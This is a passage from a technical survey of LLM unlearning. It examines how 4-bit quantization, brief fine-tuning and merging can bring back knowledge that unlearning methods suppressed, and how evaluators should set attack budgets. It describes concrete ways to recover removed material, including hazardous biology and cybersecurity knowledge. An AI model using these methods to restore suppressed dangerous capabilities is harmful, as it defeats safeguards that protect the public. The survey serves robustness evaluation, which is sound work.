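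Unlearning usually changes weights very little, because developers use low learning rates and a retain term to protect the model's other abilities. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured the changes in a Llama-2-7B model that had learned a set of news articles and then unlearned some of them by gradient difference. About 83 per cent of the weights had not changed. The average change was 0.00003 and the largest was 0.0165, while the 4-bit rounding step for the whole model was 0.268. They then rounded the weights of the original and unlearned models and counted how many had the same value in both.

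| Precision | Step for the whole model | Same rounded value, one step for the whole model | Same rounded value, one step per weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.000065 | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| 8 bits | 0.0167 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 4 bits | 0.268 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

After rounding to 4 bits, the original and unlearned models are almost identical. Since the rounded original still has most of its knowledge, so does the rounded unlearned model.

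The 8-bit row complicates this explanation. The models share 99 per cent of their rounded weights at 8 bits, yet the knowledge mostly stays removed, so sharing nearly all the weights is not enough to bring it back. The remaining one per cent of seven billion weights is 70 million, and each weight that crosses a rounding boundary changes by a full step, more than 500 times the average change. These larger changes may carry much of the effect of unlearning. The overlap figures are also probably too high for models in use, because deployment software often rounds weights in small blocks, and a block without any very large weights has a smaller step.

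### What came back at 4 bits

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* tested six methods on MUSE, the benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each in three versions: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The next table gives the main results on Harry Potter. The recitation score measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the novels match the real text, and the retain score measures how well the model answers questions about the fan encyclopedia it was supposed to remember. Both run from 0 to 100.

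| Model | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 8 bits | Recitation, 4 bits | Retain score, full precision | Retain score, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Never-exposed | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
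| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO + penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed the recitation scores by less than one point. Rounding to 4 bits brought recitation back for all four methods that protect the retain set, though much less for gradient ascent with retain training than for the others. The paper reports that models treated with such methods keep on average 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. It doesn't explain how it averaged over the methods, the measures and the two collections. On recitation of Harry Potter alone, the share kept after 4-bit rounding ranges from 21 to 89 per cent.

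These percentages compare models at the same precision, because rounding also damages the original model's memory. With gradient ascent and the penalty, the unlearned model's score is 13 per cent of the original's before rounding (13.0/99.8) and 89 per cent after it (75.6/85.3). The choice of denominator matters more on the news articles, where rounding lowers the original model's recitation score from 58.4 to 34.2. The rounded model unlearned with NPO and the penalty scores 34.1, which is about two-fifths below the unrounded original's score but almost equal to the rounded original's.

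The never-exposed model scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so rounding doesn't help a model guess. Excess recovery for gradient ascent with the penalty is 75.6 − 13.6 = 62 points, out of a possible 71.7. On the news data, recovery is weaker for gradient ascent with retain training, which scores 25.0 against 18.5 for the rounded never-exposed model and 34.2 for the rounded original. Its recovery rate is 73 per cent (25.0 / 34.2), but it recovers only about 41 per cent of the gap between those two models.

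The retain scores support the idea that rounding brings the unlearned models close to the rounded original. At full precision, the four models with a retain term scored between 33.7 and 58.6. At 4 bits, all four scored between 50.4 and 53.2, close to the rounded original's 50.5. Three of them improved and one got worse. The improvements are misleading on their own, because rounding undid the unlearning along with the damage it had caused.

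Gradient ascent alone seems to resist rounding perfectly, but only because it ruined the model, whose retain score is also zero at every precision.

More careful rounding gave much the same results. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, run general text such as Wikipedia articles through the model and adjust the rounding to keep its behaviour as close as possible to the unrounded model's. On the news articles, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with the penalty had a recitation score of 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ, against 33.8 with plain rounding. The general text probably contains too little about the forgotten articles for these methods to preserve the forgetting. The researchers did not test 2-bit rounding because it damages models too much.

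### Pretrained facts and RMU

The MUSE models learned both collections by fine-tuning, and knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on RWKU, which covers 200 famous people the models learned about in pretraining. On ordinary questions about these people, the original model scored 76.4. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3. Training the model to reply that it doesn't know lowered the score to 25.7, and rounding raised it to 47.3. After NPO, rounding raised the score less, from 36.1 to 42.7.

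Rounding therefore brings back pretrained knowledge too, but the recovery looks less complete than on MUSE. The size of the difference is unclear because the researchers did not report the original model's score after rounding. If rounding lowered that score, as it did on MUSE, these figures understate the share of knowledge that the unlearned models recovered.

Results conflict for RMU, which scrambles the activations at one layer. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, 4-bit rounding raised an RMU model's recitation score on Harry Potter from 14.2 to 50.5. In Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, rounding lowered another RMU model's score on the same benchmark from 11.1 to 8.4. The first model's retain score was zero before rounding and 41.8 afterwards, while the second's was 60.8 at full precision. The two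 teams evidently chose very different settings, and the effect of rounding on RMU seems to depend on them.

### Making unlearning survive rounding

Small weight changes can disappear in rounding, so the researchers who found this problem tried making larger ones with a method called SURE. It raises the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001, which is closer to the rates used in ordinary pretraining. To limit the damage, it updates only the modules, such as attention heads or feed-forward blocks, that seem most involved in the material to be forgotten. It scores each module by the overall size of the gradient of the forgetting loss, then updates the highest-scoring 1 per cent to 10 per cent of modules, depending on the threshold chosen.

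On Harry Potter, SURE stopped recitation from returning. NPO with retain training had a recitation score of 66.0 at 4 bits without SURE and 0.0 with it. The versions of gradient ascent and NPO that use the penalty scored about 16 with SURE, close to the never-exposed model's 13.6, instead of more than 70. (In the table that reports these experiments, some of the full-precision scores for the methods without SURE differ from those in the main results. For gradient ascent with the penalty, recitation is 23.8 instead of 13.0. The 4-bit recitation scores are the same in both.)

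The benefit was smaller when the researchers asked questions about the novels instead of testing recitation. After rounding, NPO with the penalty and SURE scored 36.9 on these questions, about the same as the rounded original's 36.8, even though it could no longer recite the books. NPO with retain training did better, scoring 24.4 against the never-exposed model's 24.1. However, its retain score at 4 bits was 43.2, compared with 53.2 without SURE and 62.0 for the never-exposed model.

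The larger updates had other drawbacks. With SURE, gradient ascent with retain training kept its retain score, but its score on general factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero. When the researchers applied the same high learning rate to the whole network instead of selected modules, the retain score fell to zero or nearly zero for three of the four methods. They also warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

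Mishra and Mehreen took a different approach with QUAIL. They added a term to gradient difference that compares the model's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates probabilities, with those of the original model on the forget set. If z is the original model's logit for a token and z′ the unlearned model's, the term is the average over all tokens of

max(0, ½ − |z′ − z|)

The term is zero once every logit has moved by at least half a point. Mishra and Mehreen argue that such a shift requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries, but this doesn't follow, because a logit depends on billions of weights and many tiny changes can add up to a large shift. Ordinary gradient ascent makes passages that the model could recite extremely unlikely, which must change some logits by far more than half a point, yet the weights still round to the same values as before.

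The results also don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the method preserves forgetting at 4 bits. On the news articles, plain gradient difference had a recitation score of 24.4 after 4-bit rounding. The ten versions with the added term scored between 24.2 and 37.0, while the rounded original scored 36.2. Only one of the ten scored lower, and so better, than plain gradient difference, by 0.2 points. Some of the others had hardly forgotten anything even before rounding. On a second dataset of misinformation from Twitter, the unlearned models matched the forgotten text more closely than the original model did at full precision, so there was no forgetting for rounding to reverse.

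More promising results come from margin self-correction, the method of Di Gennaro and colleagues. For every token in the forgotten text, the method measures how far the model prefers the true next token to its likeliest alternatives. With z(y) for the true token's logit and z(v) for the logits of the k strongest alternatives, the margin in its simplest form is

m = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(v))

Training lowers the margin only at tokens where it is too large. It stops when the share of such tokens falls below a chosen limit, so the method needs no fixed number of steps. On Harry Potter it took 65 seconds, while the competing methods that kept the model useful took at least 572 seconds.

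Margin self-correction's recitation score on Harry Potter was 0.9 both before and after 4-bit rounding, while SimNPO's rose from 0 to 71.3 in the same experiment. On questions about the novels, margin self-correction scored 25.5 after rounding, compared with 24.4 for the never-exposed model and 38.1 for the original model, both also rounded. On the news articles, rounding raised its recitation score from 1.1 to 5.8 and its question score from 19.4 to 28.8, but both stayed below the never-exposed model's.

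Di Gennaro and colleagues report no retain scores at 4 bits, so the rounded models might have lost other abilities. On the news articles, the retain score was 23.1 at full precision, against 55.3 for the never-exposed model. It is also unclear why the method survives rounding. It trains a small set of added LoRA weights at a learning rate of 0.0001, the same rate as SURE, so larger updates may explain the result just as well as the margin does. Di Gennaro and colleagues also don't say whether they merged the added weights into the model before rounding. If the weights stayed separate at full precision, rounding would not have affected the unlearning.

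*Unlearning That Lasts* also tests its method at 8 and 4 bits. The method trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the knowledge being removed, and the paper reports that rounding the weights recovered little or none of that knowledge.

### Noise, pruning and merging

Rounding is one of several ways to change a model's weights without any training text. Others are adding random noise, setting the smallest weights to zero (pruning), and averaging the model with another one (merging). The three papers that give 4-bit figures above did not test any of these others on unlearned models. Their results for rounding can't be assumed to apply to the other changes, which affect the weights differently. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* cites earlier work by Kolbeinsson and colleagues on how compression, knowledge editing and unlearning interact, but says that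 this work overlooked whether the unlearned models remained useful and so reached different conclusions.

If unlearning has changed a weight by a small amount δ, rounding usually maps the old and new weights to the same value, which removes δ. Random noise leaves δ in place and adds an unrelated change. The noise may degrade everything the model does, including its suppression of the unlearned knowledge, but it doesn't move the weights back towards their original values.

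Pruning erases δ only in the weights it sets to zero. Rounding to 4 bits also sets many small weights to zero, so the two tests overlap, but pruning leaves larger weights at their values after unlearning.

Merging may be the most dangerous of the three, because the second model can supply the missing knowledge. Averaging an unlearned model equally with the original halves every change that unlearning made, and the forgotten knowledge may return if half the change is not enough to suppress it. Its return wouldn't prove that the unlearned weights still contained the knowledge, because the original has all of it, and anyone with the original has no need to attack the unlearned version. A more realistic case is a user who merges an unlearned model with another model fine-tuned from the same original, perhaps for medicine or programming, without knowing that the second model still contains the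 removed knowledge. A fair test would merge the same second model with one never trained on that knowledge, and compare the result with the unlearned merge.

### What surviving quantization says about fine-tuning

A model that passes a quantization test may still recover the removed knowledge after a little fine-tuning, because quantization makes one fixed change to the weights, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them step by step towards answering the attacker's questions. Passing at one precision also doesn't guarantee passing at another. In the Harry Potter table, every method with a retain term passes at 8 bits and fails at 4.

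SURE shows how unlearning could survive quantization but not fine-tuning. Its changes are large enough to persist after rounding, but it leaves at least 90 per cent of the network's modules untouched. Any knowledge in those modules remains at every precision, and an attacker might recover it by fine-tuning the model to bypass the changed modules. The paper reports no fine-tuning attack on SURE, and Di Gennaro and colleagues report none on margin self-correction. Deeb and Roger recovered birth years from frozen layers, which is a reason not to assume that either method would resist such an attack.

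Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, gave Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B up to 100 unlearning requests in a row, until some of the models had collapsed on both forgotten and retained material. Brief fine-tuning brought the knowledge back in these models, but quantization did not, and neither did jailbreaks, adversarial prompts or five examples from the forget set placed in the prompt. According to Xu and colleagues, the other attacks failed because they change the weights very little or not at all, and so can't repair what unlearning has damaged.

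Part of that recovery may be new learning, because one of the fine-tuning sets was the forget set itself. Fine-tuning on retained or unrelated text restored performance more slowly.

Rounding can restore a collapsed model if its weights have stayed close to the original's. The RMU model in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* scored zero on retained knowledge at full precision, but 4-bit rounding restored that knowledge and much of the recitation. Xu and colleagues' models went through many more rounds of unlearning, which probably moved their weights too far for rounding to restore them.

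The paper that first reported the quantization problem describes rounding as a stronger test than fine-tuning. It cites an evaluation by Lynch and colleagues in which none of eight kinds of attack, including fine-tuning, made an unlearned model show even 20 per cent of the forgotten knowledge. Deeb and Roger have since recovered much more by fine-tuning, which weakens that argument. Rounding is still a useful first check because it takes little computation and has no learning rate to tune, so an evaluator can rule out many unlearning methods before spending time on fine-tuning attacks.

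## Why the knowledge returns so quickly

Fine-tuning can bring forgotten answers back within a few dozen steps. One possible reason is that unlearning methods only approximate the behaviour of a model that was never exposed to the facts. The unlearned model may still behave slightly as if it knew them, and brief fine-tuning may amplify that trace. In their work on distillation, Lee and colleagues tested this by training a model to imitate a never-exposed model, and the knowledge still came back.

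### Copying a never-exposed model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used a never-exposed model as the teacher. If p is the teacher's probability for a given next token and q is the student's, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

summed over all possible next tokens and averaged over the training text. It is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities.

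In the first of two set-ups, the original model had to forget Korean. It had 100 million weights and learned from a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean, while the never-exposed model learned only from the English. In the second, the models had 300 million weights, and the original had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The training problems were equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and short word problems. The never-exposed model received extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

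In each set-up, two students copied the teacher, one starting as the original model and the other from random weights. The copying text included the forgotten material, so the students had to match the teacher on Korean or multiplication too, and both came very close. Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the teacher on the forgotten material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and at each test kept the best score that any of them had reached.

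The student that started as the original model relearned much faster than the teacher, which had never been exposed to the knowledge, although the two had behaved almost identically before the attack. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the teacher's speed. Both students had the same target, text and loss, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Training the original model to match the teacher's outputs had left its stored ability in place. A low learning rate can't explain this, because the Korean students were trained to copy the teacher at the same learning rate used for pretraining.

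These models are tiny by current standards, and forgetting a whole language is a much broader task than forgetting a date. Still, the experiment shows that even a method that almost perfectly imitated the outputs of a model never exposed to the knowledge could leave that knowledge easy to recover. It also suggests distilling an unlearned model into new weights as a remedy.

### An effect known since the 1980s

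Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski noticed a similar effect in much smaller networks in 1986, and Hinton and Plaut analysed it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). After a network learns a set of associations between inputs and outputs, training on a new set damages its memory of the old one. Retraining it on some of the old associations also improves its performance on the others. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) attributes this recovery to the way a network spreads each association across all its connection weights.

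A made-up network with only two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is the sum of its two inputs, each multiplied by its weight. With weights 1 and 4, it has learned two associations: the inputs (1, 1) give 5, and the inputs (1, 0) give 1. Suppose unlearning subtracts 3 from both weights, leaving −2 and 1, which makes both answers wrong. An attacker now trains the network on the first association alone. Because both inputs are 1, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and training stops when they add up to 5 again, at 1 and 4. This also restores the second answer, which the attacker never supplied.

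A network never exposed to the knowledge, starting with both weights at 0, would end the same training with both at 2.5 and answer 2.5 to the second question. The unlearned network answers differently because it kept the information in the gap of 3 between its two weights, which unlearning had not changed.

In a language model, the facts in T correspond to the first association and those in V to the second. The comparison explains how independent facts can return together, but not what unlearning does to billions of weights. Researchers have proposed several answers.

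### Weights that moved too little

If unlearning shifts the weights only slightly, fine-tuning may have only a short way to push them back. The evidence from image classifiers supports this, since Siddiqui and colleagues found that methods which moved the weights further generally resisted recovery better. The usual measure is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights,

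distance = √Σ (θᵤ − θ₀)²

where θ₀ is a weight in the original model, θᵤ is the same weight after unlearning, and the sum runs over all weights.

Chen and colleagues show that distance alone is a poor guide to robustness. They added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B, moving the model a distance of 404, compared with 26 for RMU. The noisy model still scored 56.2 per cent on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, against 58.3 for the original, so it had forgotten almost nothing. When it was attacked by training on the retain set, its score fell by 2.7 points. Judged only by distance and the gain under attack, the model would have seemed very robust.

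They also tested a second idea from the work on image classifiers, that a barrier might separate the original and unlearned models. Such a barrier would appear as a rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss did not rise for any of the 42 unlearned versions of a small Llama model. Some of these relearned quickly and others slowly, so the absence of a barrier can't explain the difference in speed.

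### New neurons that suppress the old ones

A second explanation is that unlearning leaves the neurons that produce the answer intact and adds others that counteract them. Yang and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.2 3B after it had unlearned facts about celebrities. They measured the influence of each neuron, meaning each single number in a layer's activations, on the probability P of the correct answer:

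influence = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation and ∂P/∂h is how fast P changes as h increases. A positive influence supports the answer and a negative one works against it. Actually removing the knowledge should reduce the positive influences, but for most of the methods tested, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank. With gradient difference, positive influence fell only in the last layers, while negative influence grew mostly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

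This measure can show larger influences in both directions when a model has become less certain but has not gained any suppressing neurons. When the model is choosing between two answers, ∂P/∂h contains the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.09 when P is 0.9 and 0.25 when P is 0.5. Yang and colleagues found that positive influences also grew under gradient difference, so some of the change may come from a drop in certainty.

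A separate, more direct check measured how often the model favoured the correct answer over a randomly chosen wrong one at each layer. Guessing would give 50 per cent, but layers 18 to 27 of the model unlearned by gradient difference gave about 20 per cent. These layers still distinguished right answers from wrong ones but ranked them the wrong way round, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the information remained.

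The best evidence comes from changing the unlearning method. Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, adds a term to gradient difference that penalizes changes in negative influences. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, Llama correctly answered 48 per cent of questions about the rest when it had been unlearned with plain gradient difference, and 15 per cent when it had been unlearned with SSIUU. After training on 1,000 general instruction-following examples instead, the figures were 33 and 13 per cent. SSIUU also preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

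The improvement was smaller elsewhere. On Qwen 2.5, retraining on 30 per cent of the facts brought the two models to 43 and 29 per cent. On TOFU, the same attack raised the SSIUU model's score from 18 to 38 out of 100, while the model unlearned with plain gradient difference reached 52. Preventing suppression therefore seems to help, but without a comparison model that was never trained on the facts, it is unclear how much of the 38 reflects hidden knowledge.

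### Representations that can shift back

Xu and colleagues looked at whole layers instead of single neurons, using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. They compared the main direction before and after unlearning, and measured how far the centre of the activations had moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions. The mean PCA distance is this movement averaged over all layers. They also used centered kernel alignment, which compares the overall structure of two sets of activations and equals 1 when the structure is the same.

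After a single unlearning request, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forgotten text (scientific abstracts and computer code) dropped, but the model's main directions and overall structure barely changed. Relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues argue that small changes near the output can greatly alter a model's answers while leaving the deeper layers intact. Larger changes spread over many layers compound one another and become harder to reverse.

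The test applied 100 unlearning requests in a row by gradient ascent, at three learning rates. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9 per cent on the text to be forgotten and 65.5 per cent on the text to be retained. Relearning consisted of training the models on the forget sets themselves.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Retain accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning |
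|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three models had collapsed after unlearning, but the PCA distance predicted which one would not recover. That model had largely stopped working, so it is not an example of successful removal. It could not predict the forgotten text even after training on it, and it had lost the retained text too. The other two recovered to slightly above the original model's score, which suggests that some of their recovery was new learning. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that unlearning can strengthen features that relearning then uses.

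One study classifies unlearning results by whether relearning restores the forgotten knowledge and whether the retained knowledge collapses as well. The best outcome is forgetting that relearning cannot reverse, without a collapse. The method that came closest applies gradient difference only to the most influential weights. After 50 unlearning requests, Yi-6B scored 37.8 per cent on the forgotten text, and training on half the retain set raised this only to 46.9 per cent. With stronger unlearning and relearning on unrelated text, the score rose from 27.8 to 31.5 per cent.

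Xu and colleagues call this case "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is justified because neither attack used any of the forgotten text, although a tenth of it was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Accuracy on the retained text was also 10 to 14 points lower after unlearning. The PCA distance for the first of these models was 11.8, almost the same as for the gradient-ascent model in the second row of the table, which recovered fully under a stronger attack. The measure is therefore useful for detecting a badly damaged model, but not for predicting how a working one will respond to a different attack.

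### Changes in the wrong weights

Chen and colleagues argue that recovery depends on which weights unlearning changes. In a neural network layer, each weight multiplies one input, and the gradient for that weight contains the input as a factor. If the input is zero on the attacker's text, fine-tuning on that text can't change the weight. Changes to weights whose inputs are nonzero on the forgotten material and zero on everything else should therefore survive fine-tuning on the retain set. The protection should weaken once the attacker has some of the forgotten text, because that text makes those inputs nonzero again.

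They turn this into a score that needs no attack. For a weight W, let f be the typical size of its input on forget text and r the typical size on retain text:

importance for forgetting = |W| × f / r

importance for retaining = |W| × r / f

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) The alignment gap is then

gap = cos(forget importance, squared changes) − cos(retain importance, squared changes)

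where cos is the cosine similarity over all the weights and the squared changes are those that unlearning made. Random noise hits both kinds of weight alike, so it scores close to zero however large it is. On the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the score took about four minutes to compute, whereas the shortest attack took over an hour.

Forget–retain pruning is an unlearning method based on the same idea. It scores each weight in the feed-forward matrices by its rank within its row in importance for forgetting, minus a multiple of its rank for retaining, plus a bonus for large weights. It then sets the highest-scoring weights (3 per cent in the standard setting) to zero. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, averaged over forget sets of three sizes. The attack was fine-tuning for one pass through the forget and retain data together.

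| Model | Extraction strength before attack | After attack | General usefulness before attack | Distance moved | Alignment gap (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.7 | 0.000 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 120.6 | 0.393 |
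| Forget–retain pruning | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 81.4 | 3.020 |

Selective pruning moved the model further than forget–retain pruning did, yet more of the knowledge came back. Across 30 unlearned models of two sizes, the rank correlation between the alignment gap and the rise in extraction strength was −0.78 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation between the distance a model had moved and that rise was −0.36. Without the models that Chen and colleagues had pruned with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

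The remaining models still include those made by selective pruning, and the gap is nearly zero for every method that fine-tunes the whole network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score is much better at separating targeted changes from diffuse ones than at ranking diffuse methods. For instance, it can't explain why so much more knowledge returns after RMU than after NPO.

Pruning also did worse on knowledge from pretraining. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the pruned Zephyr-7B scored 34.4 per cent before training on the retain set and 37.6 afterwards. The original scored 43.0 after the same training, so the pruned model's recovery rate was 87 per cent. Pruning resisted the attack better on Qwen2.5-14B, where the pruned model scored 41.7 per cent against the original's 58.1, but it lowered the score on the MMLU exam from 78.8 to 66.8.

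### Where the explanations disagree

These accounts overlap, since a suppressing neuron is also a change in particular weights, and small weight changes usually leave a layer's representations largely intact. But they imply different strategies for developers. The noise experiment contradicts the view that distance is decisive, which implies that any large enough weight change would protect the model. Distance still affects whether the removal survives rounding.

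If suppressing neurons cause the quick recovery, preventing their growth should reduce recovery even when the weights move no further than before. SSIUU's results fit this prediction, but Yang and colleagues' main comparison does not control for how far the weights moved or which ones changed, so either could explain part of the improvement. A more direct test would switch off the suspected suppressing neurons, without any training, and check whether the answers returned.

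The alignment account predicts more specifically that a well-placed change should resist retain-set training better than training that includes forgotten text. The pruned Llama model fits this prediction, as its extraction strength rose by 0.034 after training on the retain set alone and by 0.102 after training on both sets. Longer training weakened the protection further. With a tenth of TOFU as the forget set, ten passes through both sets brought extraction strength to 0.752 in the pruned model, 0.999 in the RMU model and only 0.365 in the never-exposed model. Careful placement had slowed the return of the knowledge, but much of it was still in the remaining weights.

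## Attack budgets, hyperparameter sweeps and relearning curves

Chen and colleagues' pruned model looked fairly robust after one pass of fine-tuning, but not after ten. Readers can therefore interpret a recovery figure only if they know the attack budget, which is everything the evaluator allows the attacker to use.

### What goes into a budget

The attack budget covers the training examples and their source, the number of tokens, the number of training steps, the learning rate, the optimizer, the weights the attacker trains, and the number of settings and runs the attacker may try.

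The number of steps equals the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size (the number of examples per step). In RTT, the attack by Deeb and Roger, the model sees 628 facts six times in each run, or 3,768 examples. This would take 240 steps in batches of 16 and 942 in batches of 4, so a reader can't tell from the step count alone how much data the model saw. The number of examples can mislead too, because one example may be a single line and another a long document.

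The effect of a learning rate depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by the learning rate, so a weight with a tiny gradient hardly moves. Adam, a common choice for language models, rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Lion, which Deeb and Roger used, keeps only the sign of each weight's change, so it moves every weight by about the same amount. An attack that uses Lion at a rate of 10⁻⁷ is therefore quite different from one that uses plain gradient descent at the same rate.

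The attacker can train all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster than full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning is not always the stronger attack.

Developers usually get many trials to tune an unlearning method, and an evaluator has to decide how many the attacker gets. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding good settings for an existing method took up to seven runs, and that moving to another model or dataset took six more. One NPO run on a model with a billion weights took about 20 minutes, while computing a test score took about three seconds. The developer has to test each result because the training loss kept moving in one direction while the test scores first improved and then got worse. Comparing a defence that had seven trials with an attack that had one favours the defence.

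### Relearning time

Relearning time, an early measure, is the number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain its accuracy on the forgotten data. Deeb and Roger list two 2020 papers by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto that used it on deep networks, followed by Tarun and colleagues in 2023 and Lynch and colleagues in 2024. A variant fine-tunes the model on a small, fixed number of forgotten examples and measures how much accuracy returns. According to Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, some earlier work gave the time in seconds, so the result also depended on hardware speed.

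The number of fine-tuning steps an unlearned model takes to regain its accuracy has to be compared with the number a never-exposed model takes to learn the same material. Suppose the unlearned model takes 40 steps. If the never-exposed model takes 45, there was almost nothing left to recover, but if it takes 900, the unlearned model had kept a great deal.

A method can also score well on relearning time just by making fine-tuning slow or difficult. Two such methods show how much the test's result can depend on the attacker's settings.

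### RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise and TAR (tampering attack resistance) both date from 2024. RepNoise adds noise to a language model's internal representations of harmful material, so that fine-tuning has less to build on. Deeb and Roger tested a model that the RepNoise researchers supplied. They split the data those researchers had used for the method into parts with little overlap, then ran RTT with more learning rates and numbers of passes than they used for other methods. The attack raised the model's accuracy to the level the original model reached with the same training. An evaluator who tried only one setting could easily have missed this.

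Deeb and Roger did not attack TAR themselves, but they note that the paper introducing it had already shown it to be vulnerable to a different kind of fine-tuning, parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA. They conclude that RTT with an extensive search would still expose knowledge behind defences of this kind. That is a sensible presumption, but it rests on one attack of their own and one result from another paper.

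Attack settings matter so much because fine-tuning works only within a range of learning rates. Lower rates barely change the model, and higher ones ruin it. A defence can shift this range without removing any knowledge, much as Rosati and colleagues slowed a model's training by rescaling its weights. An attack tuned on the original model may then use a learning rate outside the defended model's range.

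The evaluator therefore has to repeat the search for every model in the comparison, including the never-exposed model. A badly chosen learning rate would keep that model's score too low and make the recovery look larger than it is.

### Light attacks in recent papers

Some papers from 2026 still rely on one or two short attacks. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about whether a question falls within the forbidden subject and to refuse if it does. They then tried to undo this by fine-tuning on 15 examples from the forget set for one pass, or on 5 examples for three passes, so each attack used 15 examples, counting repeats. RTT uses about 250 times as many in each run and repeats the run at six learning rates. On hazardous biology, the model's unlearning score, on a scale of 0 to 10, fell from 7.01 to 6.56 with the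 first attack and to 6.62 with the second. Liao and colleagues conclude that their method remains stable under relearning.

The result supports only the claim that the model still refused sensibly after the attacks. The score averages another model's ratings of each reply's relevance, clarity of refusal and helpfulness, so it does not measure whether the biology remains in the weights. Testing that would require measuring correct answers after an attack strong enough to remove the refusals.

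Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report a light attack that succeeded in *BLADE*. They fine-tuned their unlearned models for one pass over TOFU's forget set, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and with one random seed. The forget sets contain 40, 200 or 400 question-and-answer pairs, and a pass through the smallest in batches of 32 would take only two steps. Both BLADE and its strongest competitor, PDU, performed worse after the attack. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this among BLADE's limitations and suspect that the method pushes the model only just far enough to remove the forgotten text.

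Knowledge removed with BLADE can also be recovered without training. BLADE puts its changes into LoRA adapters, and switching these off restores the original model, which the paper counts as an advantage. But anyone who receives the adapters separately from the model can do the same, so a developer would have to merge them into the weights before publishing.

A light attack can show that a removal method failed, but it can't show much when the method withstands it. If the attack recovers none of the removed knowledge, the model may well withstand a customer's brief fine-tuning too, but a determined attacker would try harder. BLADE's failure is less clear-cut because the attack data contained the answers, so the model may have learned some of them from that data.

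### Relearning curves

A relearning curve plots performance on the forgotten material against training steps or examples. Recording one adds little time to an attack, since each test takes seconds and the training takes minutes.

A separate curve for each learning rate is hard to compare across models, so Lee and colleagues combined theirs into a worst case. In symbols,

W(k) = the highest accuracy after k steps, over all learning rates tried

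When the measure is the loss, as in their experiment with Korean, the worst case is the lowest loss. W need not follow any single run, because a high learning rate may give the lowest loss in the first few steps and a lower rate may do so later. W describes an attacker who already knows the best rate for each length of attack. An attacker who had to search for it by trying ten rates for 500 steps each would need 5,000 steps. Lee and colleagues also trained the original model to copy one that was never exposed to the knowledge, and found that it relearned faster than the never-exposed model at every learning rate. This is stronger evidence than the worst case alone.

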